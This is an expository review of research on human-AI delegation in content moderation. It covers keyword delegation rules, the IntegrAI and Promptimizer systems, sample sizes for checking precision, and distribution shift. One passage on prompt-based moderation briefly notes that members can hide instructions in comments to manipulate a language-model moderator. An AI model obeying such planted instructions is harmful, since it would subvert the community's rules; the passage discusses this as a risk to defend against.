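Conditional delegation depends on people recognizing where a model goes wrong. After the task, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their confidence in the classifier did not differ significantly between the sites. In the labels group, average confidence was 3.6 on Wikipedia and 3.8 on Reddit, although almost half of the classifier's "toxic" predictions on Reddit were wrong.

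This looks like misplaced trust, but the wording of the statement makes it hard to be sure. Participants rated whether they trusted the model "to correctly identify most toxic comments", which describes recall. The model's recall was slightly higher on Reddit, so someone who took the statement literally had no reason to be less confident there.

Participants also rated whether their team of moderators would feel comfortable relying on the classifier together with the new rules. Average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.0 on Wikipedia and from 3.4 to 3.6 on Reddit, again without a significant difference. Yet 6% of the reports would have been wrong on Wikipedia and between 32% and 41% on Reddit. Participants also felt about equally successful on both sites. Lai and colleagues had shut down their own classifier on a real subreddit because moderators complained about false reports, so people who have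 to deal with such reports may be harder to satisfy than people who imagine them in a survey.

### Why the Reddit result is hard to interpret

The experiment is often useful for comparing familiar and unfamiliar data, but the two sets of comments also differ in other ways. Lai and colleagues mention that the classifier was better on one set, that people write differently on the two sites, and that crowdworkers may know Reddit better than Wikipedia's discussion pages. Some of the slurs may also have worked especially well on this Reddit set by chance.

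The labels differ as well. Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a Wikipedia comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Qian and colleagues asked whether a Reddit comment was hate speech and gave workers Facebook's definition, a direct attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Calling someone an idiot is a personal attack, but it usually isn't hate speech under that definition. A classifier trained to find personal attacks will flag it, which will be a mistake according to the Reddit labels.

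Participants faced the same mismatch. One of their practice comments was "Go fuck yourself", which is abusive but doesn't target anyone's race, religion or other protected characteristic. Someone who learned the meaning of "toxic" from such examples could choose a word that found abuse well and still lose money on Reddit. The mismatch probably made the classifier and the rules for ordinary swearwords look worse than they were. Slurs fitted the definition of hate speech well, which would also help to explain why the manual group, whose rules included many slurs, did so well.

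Label quality may also have contributed. At least ten people judged each Wikipedia comment, but only three judged each Reddit comment, and two votes were enough to label it hate speech. The Reddit workers read each comment as part of a conversation, whereas the classifier was given only the comment itself. Even the people judging Wikipedia comments often disagreed. Wulczyn and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

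For both sites, Lai and colleagues scored the rules on the same comments that participants had searched when writing them. This is less of a problem than it was for the ten best words that Lai and colleagues picked out themselves, because participants never saw the correct labels and so couldn't pick words by their measured precision. But the experiment didn't measure how well a list would work on comments written months later, when people have found new insults or started using old ones differently. Real moderators could revise their rules, and they would have experience and records of past decisions that the crowdworkers lacked. Lai and colleagues expect experts to do better, but they did not test any.

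### No replication with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 37 non-programmers built personal filters for YouTube comments by labeling examples, by writing rules and by describing in plain language what a large language model should remove. Each participant first labeled 100 comments as a personal standard for scoring the filters, then had 15 minutes with each method.

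The language model's filters caught the most unwanted comments, with precision similar to that of the other methods. But they often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and participants struggled to convey their finer preferences. Some started writing prompts that resembled keyword rules. People found actual rules easiest for filtering out a specific topic or event. Wang and colleagues tested whether people can tell a model what they want, which is a different skill from recognizing where an existing model is reliable.

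Other recent work is less directly relevant. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants chose between their own answer and an AI's one case at a time, without setting conditions in advance. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) doesn't test delegation rules, but it reports accuracies between 85.6% and 91.9% on a set of Gab and Reddit conversations, apparently the one Qian and colleagues published. gpt-oss-20b, a large language model, scored highest, but DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was only about one percentage point behind. This suggests that the classifier in the 2022 experiment did badly on Reddit mainly because it was trained on Wikipedia comments, and less because BERT is old.

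If a model separated hateful from harmless Reddit comments more reliably, delegation rules would probably have an advantage over report-all rules there, but they would also be able to add less to the model's own precision.

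## How can people find and check the cases where a model is reliable?

Keyword search only works if someone thinks of the right word, and most participants in the 2022 experiment thought of insults. Moderators could also base conditions on other properties of a comment. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains that AutoModerator can check a post's length, account age and number of user reports, so a team could, for example, delegate only comments from new accounts. A program can also search for suitable conditions if labeled cases are available.

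In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced IntegrAI, a program that looks for groups of cases on which people use a model's answer when they should ignore it, or ignore it when they should use it. They describe it as a way to learn conditional delegation rules automatically. In their experiments, however, a person still saw every case and made the final decision, and the rules were advice about when to trust the model.

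### How IntegrAI finds regions and describes them

IntegrAI works in four steps:

1. **Recording what people do.** People work on a set of cases alone and with the model, and the researchers record their answers and when they adopt the model's. For the main task, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, 25 people took part. The researchers obtained data on 400 images and used them to predict how people would behave on the rest.
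2. **Searching for regions.** A program converts each case into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that places similar cases close together. A region is a neighborhood in this space, along with a recommendation to use or ignore the model.
3. **Describing the regions.** A large language model, GPT-3.5, reads captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, then writes a short description.
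4. **Teaching them.** For each region, users try one example and learn whether they and the model were right. They then see the description, the recommendation and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the second step, the program looks for the region and recommendation with the largest gain:

gain = errors people make there now − errors they would make if they followed the recommendation.

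Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 night-time photographs and the model makes 12. The gain from recommending the model in this region is 18 fewer errors. A region must also contain a minimum share of all cases, so that it is worth learning. After choosing one region, the program assumes that people will follow the recommendation and searches for the next.

In the third step, the program also finds the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description using both. In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description left out that they were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the final description specified an "uncongested highway".

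### The lessons helped on only one of two tasks

For the traffic-light task, Mozannar and colleagues recruited four groups of 50 people, who each judged 20 images in each of their conditions. The other task used multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU. Participants answered 15 questions per condition and could see GPT-3.5's answers and one-sentence explanations. Some participants took the lessons, some saw the recommendation for each case while they worked, and some had both.

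| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the model without them (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple comparisons). People also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. None of the other conditions differed significantly from using the model without lessons.

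It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement. Another group practiced on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions, and its examples came from regions that an older method had found. This group reached 80.4%, about two points less than the group with the full lessons, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Many of the descriptions were also too vague to be useful. One described a region as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car.

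On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. When people saw only the recommendations, their accuracy fell by about five points, though this could be chance (p = 0.10), and they took six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed because GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants and its explanations were convincing. People who already do well by following the model have little to gain from learning when to follow it. Bad recommendations can also mislead them. A sample screen in the paper advises users to ignore the model's correct answer to a question about inherited traits.

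IntegrAI would be difficult for most moderators to use because it needs cases with known answers. The regions it finds also may not match the real ones. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by simulating people and models with known strengths and weaknesses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the regions scored 0.41 on exam questions but less than 0.1 on two sets of photographs. A program can apply the mathematical definition of a region exactly, but people need a readable description, and they may disagree about whether a road is "uncongested".

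### Writing the condition as a prompt

Moderators can also describe the cases in a plain-language instruction, called a *prompt*, and use a language model to find the comments that fit. Reddit's Rules Hub works in a similar way. Prompts need no labeled data and can express ideas that keywords can't, such as "insults aimed at another member".

In the YouTube filter experiment by Wang and colleagues, filters written as prompts had a final recall 23 percentage points higher than rules and 21 points higher than filters trained on labeled examples. The precision of rules was 10 points higher than that of labeled examples but not significantly different from that of prompts. People looked at an average of 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labeling.

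More work on rules or prompts hardly improved precision. Participants preferred to add new categories of unwanted comments rather than narrow the ones they had, and many found narrowing more tiring. Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because Wang and colleagues chose the comments so that about half would count as toxic. Participants wanted to remove 35% of them on average, far more than in most comment sections.

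A prompt can also fail unpredictably. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. With a keyword rule, people can at least see which word caused a mistake.

### What Promptimizer lets people do

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a system meant to make prompts easier to correct. Users start with a short description of the comments they want to catch. The system runs the language model five times on each comment and selects 20 comments for users to label, giving priority to those with conflicting verdicts. It then rewrites the prompt as an overall description with separate lists of what to catch and what to ignore.

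When users later notice mistakes, they can pick one and explain why it was wrong, or choose from a list of common types of mistake. The system then suggests a few small changes to the prompt and estimates how many mistakes each would fix and how many new ones it would cause. Users can also edit the prompt themselves or label more comments.

In a laboratory study, 16 people compared Promptimizer with a fully automatic method that rewrites prompts using only the labels. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, and they rated its changes as easier to understand and its filters as more accurate. But after three rounds of changes, its filters were not measurably better, with 72% precision compared with 73% for the automatic method, and 60% recall for both. As with the explanations in the 2022 experiment, giving people more insight and control did not make the results more precise.

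The study also reports average F1 scores of about 0.75, but F1 cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, which is about 0.66 here. At least one of these measures must be misreported or defined differently, so the absolute figures are uncertain. The comparison between the two methods may still hold, since the differences were small on every measure.

Wang and colleagues also built Promptimizer into Puffin, a tool for YouTube creators, and gave it to ten creators for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read, such as ideas for new videos. Six wanted to keep using it. The study had no comparison group and did not measure precision, so it mainly shows that people can fit this kind of work into their routine. Filters for irrelevant comments worked badly because the language model had no information about the video. The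 cost was also high, at $20 to $30 per creator per week with a language model from 2023.

One creator realized while labeling comments that he had no clear idea what he wanted to catch. This is a problem for any method of writing conditions, because people can't check whether a filter is right until they decide which comments it should catch.

### Why a prompt is not enough

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that communities should not rely on prompts alone, partly because a moderator's prompt is not the only set of instructions a language model receives. Instructions from the company that developed the model take priority, and if they conflict with the prompt, the model may not apply the community's rule as written. Members can also try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in their comments (prompt injection).

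Neumann and colleagues also argue that moderators learn about their community's members by applying rules and discussing difficult cases, and use this knowledge to improve the rules. If a model applies the rules, moderators may lose this expertise. They may also start writing rules that suit the model better than the members, or keep their prompts secret so that people can't evade them. Since a model can't take responsibility for a decision, Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist people, and that members must be able to appeal.

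The paper presents no experiment, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur. Some of them also affect keyword rules, which people evade by misspelling words. But moderators can trace how a keyword rule fails, whereas a prompt might work on every comment they try and still fail on a similar one. Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend testing how much changes in the prompt affect a model's verdicts. Moderators who use prompts as conditions would also have to check a sample of the results, as they would for a keyword.

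### How many verdicts to check

To estimate a delegation rule's precision, moderators can run it on recent comments, draw a random sample of the comments it would report, and judge whether each one is toxic. The sample has to be random because the newest or highest-scoring reports may be unusually easy to classify. It should also exclude comments used to train the model, because the model will probably do better on those.

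If k of n sampled verdicts are right, the best estimate of precision is p = k/n. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values around it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With z = 1.96, this is a 95% interval, meaning about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true precision. The table shows the result when 90% of the sampled verdicts are right.

| Right verdicts | 95% interval for precision |
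|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

Twenty verdicts are enough to reject a terrible rule but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one. Even if all 20 verdicts are "right", the rule's precision could still be 84%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many comments, so most volunteers would have little reason to check far more than 100. To check a list of rules, they should sample from the combined set of reports it produces, which measures the list's union precision.

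A sample of the comments that the rule reports doesn't include the toxic comments it misses. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of moderation on the social network Bluesky, therefore used two samples. In a sample of posts that the moderation service had labeled as harmful, 84% really were. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts from the whole network, the service had caught only 22% of the harmful ones. Estimating recall, the share of harmful posts that are caught, takes much more work because harmful posts are rare. In the random sample of Wikipedia comments, 0.9% were personal attacks, so 1,000 comments would contain only about nine attacks.

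Moderators' past decisions contain mistakes, so a team that relies on them to check a rule could badly underestimate its precision. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) compared GPT-3.5's classifications with moderators' decisions on r/worldnews, a large subreddit. When they reviewed the comments that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, they agreed with the model on 48% of them, though they were not moderators of the community and may have misunderstood some of its norms. Reviewing only the apparent mistakes could lead to an overestimate, since it can raise the estimated precision but never lower it. It is better to judge a random sample again without looking at either the old decisions or the model's classifications.

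### Why the best word looks better than it is

When a moderator picks the best-scoring of many words, its measured precision tends to overstate its true precision, as with the top ten words in the 2022 study. Suppose a moderator tests 50 words by judging 20 reports for each, and every word has a true precision of 80%. An average word will get 16 of its 20 verdicts right, but some will do better by luck. There is a 97% chance that at least one word gets 19 or 20 right, and a 44% chance that at least one gets all 20 right. On average, the best word will appear to be about 97% precise, although its true precision is still 80%.

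The Wilson interval assumes that the moderator chose the word before looking at the results, so it doesn't correct for a choice made afterwards. If all 20 verdicts for a word are right but its true precision is 80%, the interval starts at 84% and excludes the true value.

The moderator can correct this error by judging a fresh sample. Of 100 new reports for the winning word, about 80 will be right, because the luck that made the word win doesn't carry over to comments that weren't used to choose it. The moderator can use the new sample for this only once, because testing five finalists on it and picking the best would bring back some of the error. In practice, moderators could use small samples to narrow down a long list of words, choose the final rules, and then judge one larger sample from everything those rules report.

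Mozannar and colleagues followed this principle when they searched for regions in 70% of their traffic-light images and tested participants on the other 30%. They were less strict with the introduction that all participants read, which listed types of images on which the model did unusually well or badly. They listed every type with a p-value of up to 0.05, without correcting for the number of types they tested. At that threshold, about five in 100 types would appear on the list even if the model did equally well on all of them. They acknowledge that a rigorous analysis would need a correction.

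### How Reddit moderators check their rules

Moderators rarely have the tools for such checks. Song and colleagues interviewed five Reddit moderators who wrote AutoModerator rules and found that none had a way to test a rule before using it. Two published test posts from spare accounts to see whether AutoModerator caught them. A few invented posts can show whether a rule works technically, but not how many harmless posts it will remove.

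Mistakes were also hard to find afterwards. The moderators noticed missed posts when users reported them, but they learned about wrongly removed posts mainly from complaints or by searching a log. One said he didn't check the log very often. Many users never complain, so a rule can keep making the same mistake for a long time. Lai and colleagues point out that moderators need better tools for auditing keyword rules.

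ModSandbox, built by Song and colleagues, lets moderators try out a rule on existing posts. It lists likely mistakes first and highlights the part of the rule that caused them. In a study with 20 moderators, those who used it wrote more consistent and more sophisticated rules than those who used a basic version. Because the list puts likely mistakes first, it is useful for improving a rule but can't be used to estimate the rule's precision.

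### When to check again

A delegation rule's precision depends on the model as well as the word, so a new version of the model makes every earlier check out of date. Report-all rules have an advantage here because they don't change when the model does. Moderators can save work by keeping the comments they have already judged and running the new model on them. If its verdicts differ from the old model's on many of those comments, the rules need a full review; otherwise, checking a smaller sample of recent comments may be enough.

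When a community changes its rules, some of the old judgments no longer apply. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked the rules of many subreddits for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of these rules per week, which could add up to almost one edit for every two rules over a year. One subreddit, r/antiwork, replaced "No politicians, no CEOs" with a rule that also banned employers, landlords and police officers. Larger changes are less common. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), which followed subreddits until 2023, found that most changed their general type of rules only once or twice.

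Changes in language are harder to notice because nobody announces them. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that moderators have to keep updating AutoModerator as users' behavior and language change. If members start using an insult affectionately, a delegation rule may produce more false reports, which moderators could find by checking a new sample of reports. If members start misspelling the insult to avoid the rule, the rule's recall may fall while its precision stays the same. Moderators would discover this only by reading comments that the rule does not report.

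Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can fall simply because a smaller share of a forum's posts break the rules. A small regular check can catch large drops. Suppose moderators judge 20 random reports every month and investigate whenever fewer than 16 are right. If precision has fallen from 90% to 70%, they will notice in the first month about three times out of four. If it is still 90%, they will investigate unnecessarily in about one month out of 23. They would notice a fall to 80% in any given month only 37% of the time, so detecting smaller declines reliably requires larger samples or combining several months of results.

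## Does unfamiliar data make human-AI teams better or worse?

When a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar data, people have more to correct. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, therefore expected people to contribute most where a model is weakest. They argued that earlier experiments had underrated human-AI teams by testing them only on data similar to the model's training data, which left people little to add.

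Lai and colleagues, by contrast, expected conditional delegation to work less well on unfamiliar data, because it depends on finding cases that the model handles well, and they thought such cases would be harder to find there. Their results fit this expectation, since people and the classifier achieved complementary performance only on the familiar Wikipedia comments. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan worked on both studies.

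### Predicting reoffending and recognizing professions

Liu and colleagues used three datasets. With ICPSR, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. With COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. With BIOS, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

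To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained a simple model on only part of each dataset. They used defendants aged 25 or over for ICPSR, defendants aged 26 or over for COMPAS, and biographies of at least 281 characters for BIOS. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were then unfamiliar to the models. The researchers chose the cutoffs that made accuracy fall the most, so the drops are larger than an arbitrary cutoff would produce.

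Each task had 1,296 crowdworkers, split into six groups of 216, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the model. Two groups saw its predictions and explanations only during practice, and the other three also saw them while making their decisions. The table compares the model with the group that had no help.

| Cases | People alone | Model alone | Model's lead |
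|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 points |
| ICPSR, unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 points |
| COMPAS, familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 points |
| COMPAS, unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 points |
| BIOS, familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 points |
| BIOS, unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 points |

On familiar cases, all six groups were less accurate than the model on every task (p < 0.001). On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, but no group was significantly more accurate than the model. Four of the six groups were slightly more accurate than it on ICPSR, and one was on COMPAS. On BIOS, all six were still significantly less accurate.

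The smaller gap is weak evidence that people and models work better together on unfamiliar data. It also appeared in the group that had no help from the model. On ICPSR and COMPAS, it arose because the model's accuracy fell further than people's. On ICPSR, the model's accuracy fell 13.4 points and people's fell 5.0.

### How many mistakes people have to catch

Some arithmetic shows why a weak model is easier to beat. Suppose a model is right on a share a of cases. People who review its predictions correct a share c of the wrong ones and spoil a share s of the right ones. The team's accuracy is

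a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than the model's own accuracy only when

c/s > a/(1 − a).

For a team to beat the model on the familiar ICPSR cases, people would have to correct wrong predictions at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. That ratio falls to 1.2 on the unfamiliar cases, and for the biographies it falls from 5.3 to 3.3. So a team can overtake a model on unfamiliar data even if people become no better at recognizing its mistakes. That may be of little practical use, though, because a team that narrowly beats a model with 55% accuracy is still wrong on more than four cases in ten. The ICPSR test cases were balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

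On ICPSR, all six groups agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and half of the groups did so on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at detecting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But three of the groups could not see the predictions while deciding, so their lower agreement only means that they and the model tended to be wrong about different cases.

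This difference is valuable because people can't correct a mistake they would also make themselves. Showing them the AI's predictions seems to have reduced the difference. On unfamiliar ICPSR cases, the three groups that saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than the group that had no help.

By contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more often on unfamiliar biographies, though the difference was significant in only one group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts may have left people unsure, so they turned to the model.

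*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied *covariate shift*, in which the kinds of cases change but the relationship between a case and its correct answer stays the same. According to Lai and colleagues, the study found that people relied on a model more on unfamiliar data, even though the model performed worse there. People might do this whenever unfamiliar cases are difficult for them too. The team would then lose its human check on the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong.

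### Letting people experiment with the model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people would spot more mistakes if they could experiment with the model. In the interactive version, participants could change a defendant's age, race or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Those who used it took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

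The feature did not make participants significantly more accurate, or less likely to agree with wrong predictions, than those who saw ordinary explanations. Participants who used it still found the model's help more useful on the two reoffending tasks.

The researchers then asked participants which features of a defendant had influenced them most. On COMPAS, those who had used the interactive version named race and sex more often than the others, and the seriousness of the charge less often. On ICPSR, they named age and type of offense more often and prior convictions less often, although prior convictions were among the three features most closely related to the outcome. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases. However, they call this part of the study exploratory, and race was one of the three most predictive features in the COMPAS data. Participants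 may also have paid more attention to age and race because the controls let them change those features.

A pilot study with 15 students shows why people's objections to a model can be unreliable. One participant overruled the model because drug offenses seemed too minor to suggest that a defendant would break the terms of release. Another could not see why the model treated a violent offense as a sign that a defendant would comply. A pattern that looks wrong can be real, so someone who rejects every surprising prediction will reject some correct ones. The researchers suggest that people facing serious consequences may be more careful.

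### Teams do best when people are good at the task

These results fit a broader pattern found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

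Human-AI teams outperformed either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. When the task was recognizing fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the team reached 69%, less than the AI alone. When it was recognizing birds, people alone reached 81% and the team reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

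If this is right, unfamiliar data should help a team only when people's own judgment stays accurate. Crowdworkers predicting reoffending did not meet this condition, since their accuracy fell to about 55%. The review did not examine distribution shift as a factor, so it supports this reading only indirectly.

The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes in selecting papers or copying figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

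The update also found that teams did better relative to the stronger partner when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks (p = 0.031). This is encouraging for delegation, but the 2024 review found no significant effect. Only three of its experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their positive average effect (g = 0.22, 95% CI −0.42 to 0.87) could easily have been due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in ways that affect the results.

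Part of the problem may be that participants rarely learn how reliable the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 review, found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether an answer was right. Teams did somewhat better when experiments gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results when people also received feedback and worse results when they didn't. If the pattern is causal, a moderation team that starts using a classifier on a new platform would benefit from checking some of its classifications early on, because experience with familiar data could mislead them.

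The skill of whoever divides the work may matter even when an AI divides it. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), language models shared a maze with a person. The model and the person each had a figure that could reach the target, and on each turn the model chose whether to move its own figure or let the person move theirs. Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. These three almost always took the first move when their route was shorter or equally long, and gave it to the person about 80% of the time when the person's route was shorter.

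The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone and involved the person on most turns regardless of who was closer. Li and colleagues conclude that a high rate of human involvement can reflect either good judgment or a lack of ability. Their evidence is limited because the only human players were four of the researchers. The models could also see the whole maze, whereas moderators facing unfamiliar comments don't know where a classifier is reliable.

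A division of work that suits one kind of data doesn't always suit another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a formula that merges human and AI predictions. The researchers fitted it on some topics and tested it on another. It performed about as well as before on some topics and better on one type of forecasting question, but the results were mixed overall. The changes in performance sometimes coincided with a change in how closely human and AI predictions were related.

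### What delegation needs instead

When people review every case, they can improve on a model by correcting the mistakes they notice, even if those mistakes are scattered at random. People who delegate in advance can only choose which groups of cases to give the model, so they need groups on which it performs well.

Suppose people delegate a share d of the cases and decide the rest themselves. Compared with using the model for everything, they gain

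(1 − d) × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy), measured on the cases they keep.

Compared with deciding everything themselves, they gain

d × (model's accuracy − people's accuracy), measured on the cases they delegate.

Delegation beats both the model alone and people alone only if the model is better on the delegated cases and people are better on the others. The ICPSR results meet this condition. If people had delegated the defendants aged 25 or over and judged the younger ones themselves, accuracy on an equal mix of the two groups would have been about 62.2%, compared with 61.7% for the model alone and 58.4% for people alone. The gain over the model is tiny because people were only 0.9 points more accurate than the model on the younger defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. On COMPAS and BIOS, the same kind of rule would have done worse than the model alone, because the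 model was more accurate than people even on unfamiliar cases.

Liu and colleagues did not test such rules, but Lai and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which judges would specify in advance when to see or hide a risk estimate. A rule like this requires some cases that are familiar to the model. If every defendant were under 25, there would be no cases to delegate to the model unless people could find another group on which it still did well. The participants who wrote rules for Reddit faced this problem, because the classifier had not been trained on comments from that site.

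Moderation also differs from predicting crime because people decide what counts as toxic, while the accuracy of a crime prediction depends on what the defendant later does. Someone who reads a comment can therefore often tell whether the classifier is wrong, even on an unfamiliar site. But moderators don't have time to read every comment. The median participant in the study by Liu and colleagues took over nine minutes to practice, judge 20 cases and answer a survey. Participants in the delegation experiment spent 10 to 13 minutes writing rules that covered a collection of more than 22,000 comments.

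The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Delegation improved on the classifier alone by more on Reddit, where the labels group raised precision by about 14 points, than on Wikipedia, where it raised precision by 5. This fits the expectation that people add more where a model is weak, although Wikipedia also left less room for improvement. On Reddit, delegation lost its advantage over people's own keyword rules. Distribution shift had lowered the classifier's performance, so the keyword rules were harder to beat than the classifier alone.

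In more than 95% of the systems covered by the 2024 review, a person made the final decision and could ignore the AI. In the delegation groups, every rule had to use the classifier, even for a slur that was more useful without it. The gain that the review suggests may therefore not apply to Reddit, even though the keyword rules there were better than the classifier alone. Moderators who can choose between a delegation rule and a report-all rule for each word can leave out a bad model. With good choices, they should do at least as well as with either kind of rule alone.

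### Why delegation had no advantage on Reddit

Three explanations are plausible: the classifier was weaker, some keywords worked well without it, and the platform was different. The first has the most direct support, because the classifier flagged toxic comments at roughly 60 times the rate of harmless ones on Wikipedia but only about 4 times on Reddit.

But even a ratio of 4 should have improved precision a great deal. On Reddit, the average report-all rule was 63% precise. If the classifier had kept its ratio of 4 among comments containing the chosen words, it would have raised precision to about 87%. The delegation groups averaged only 61% to 63%, even though eight of the ten most popular words in the labels group were also among the manual group's ten. So the ratio among comments containing the chosen words was probably close to 1, which means the classifier barely distinguished toxic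 comments from harmless ones.

The same calculation for Wikipedia gives a ratio of about 4 among comments containing the chosen words, compared with 60 overall. These are rough estimates because the groups' lists differed. They suggest that on both sites the classifier reacted partly to the same swearwords and slurs that people chose. It could still remove many false reports on Wikipedia, but it added almost nothing to the keywords on Reddit.

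The second explanation, that some keywords work well without a model, explains the rewards better than the precision. Most of the reward on Reddit came from two common slurs, and using the classifier on them gained nothing. But about 31% of the reports from the manual group's complete lists were wrong on Reddit, compared with 21% on Wikipedia. A good classifier would therefore have had more false reports to remove on Reddit, so the strength of the keywords can't fully explain why the classifier didn't help.

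The change of platform could have produced the same result in several ways. Crowdworkers may know Reddit better than Wikipedia's discussion pages, which would have helped them choose words without a model. The definition of a toxic comment also changed, from a personal attack to hate speech, so the classifier can look unable to separate toxic from harmless comments even when it does what it was trained to do. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the correct label for the same comment has changed.

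The experiment can't separate these causes, because the classifier's performance, the vocabulary and the definition all changed at once. Liu and colleagues kept the definition constant by splitting each dataset by defendants' age or biography length, but their unfamiliar cases also differed in difficulty from the familiar ones. People working without help did worse on younger defendants and better on short biographies, and distribution shift in the model can't explain either change.

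Researchers could test the explanations for Reddit one at a time. They could ask new judges to label the reported Reddit comments as personal attacks or not, and score the existing rules again. If delegation regained its advantage, the change in definition would explain much of the earlier loss. They could also apply the rules with a classifier trained on other Reddit comments, which would improve the model while keeping the platform and keywords the same. They could also repeat the Wikipedia experiment with a weakened classifier. If delegation lost its advantage there too, a weak model would be enough to cause the problem, even on familiar data.

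## Can the model decide for itself when to hand a case to a person?

A delegation rule only works if people can tell in advance where a classifier is reliable, and that proved difficult on Reddit. Developers can instead build a system that judges each new case after deployment, so nobody has to guess which words matter. But such a system must estimate how likely the classifier is to be wrong, and on unfamiliar data that estimate can be as unreliable as the classifier's predictions.

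### Confidence thresholds

In *selective prediction*, the model decides only the cases where its confidence passes a threshold, and people decide the rest. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments and lets the classifier decide those that score above 0.9 or below 0.1. If there are 800 such comments and the classifier gets 16 wrong, coverage is 80% and accuracy on those comments is 98%. With stricter limits of 0.97 and 0.03, the classifier might decide only 600 comments and get 6 wrong. Accuracy would rise to 99%, but moderators would have to read 400 comments instead of 200.

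A threshold works with any classifier that produces a score, and it needs no information about the moderators. But the forum needs its own labeled comments to know how accurate the classifier will be at a given threshold.

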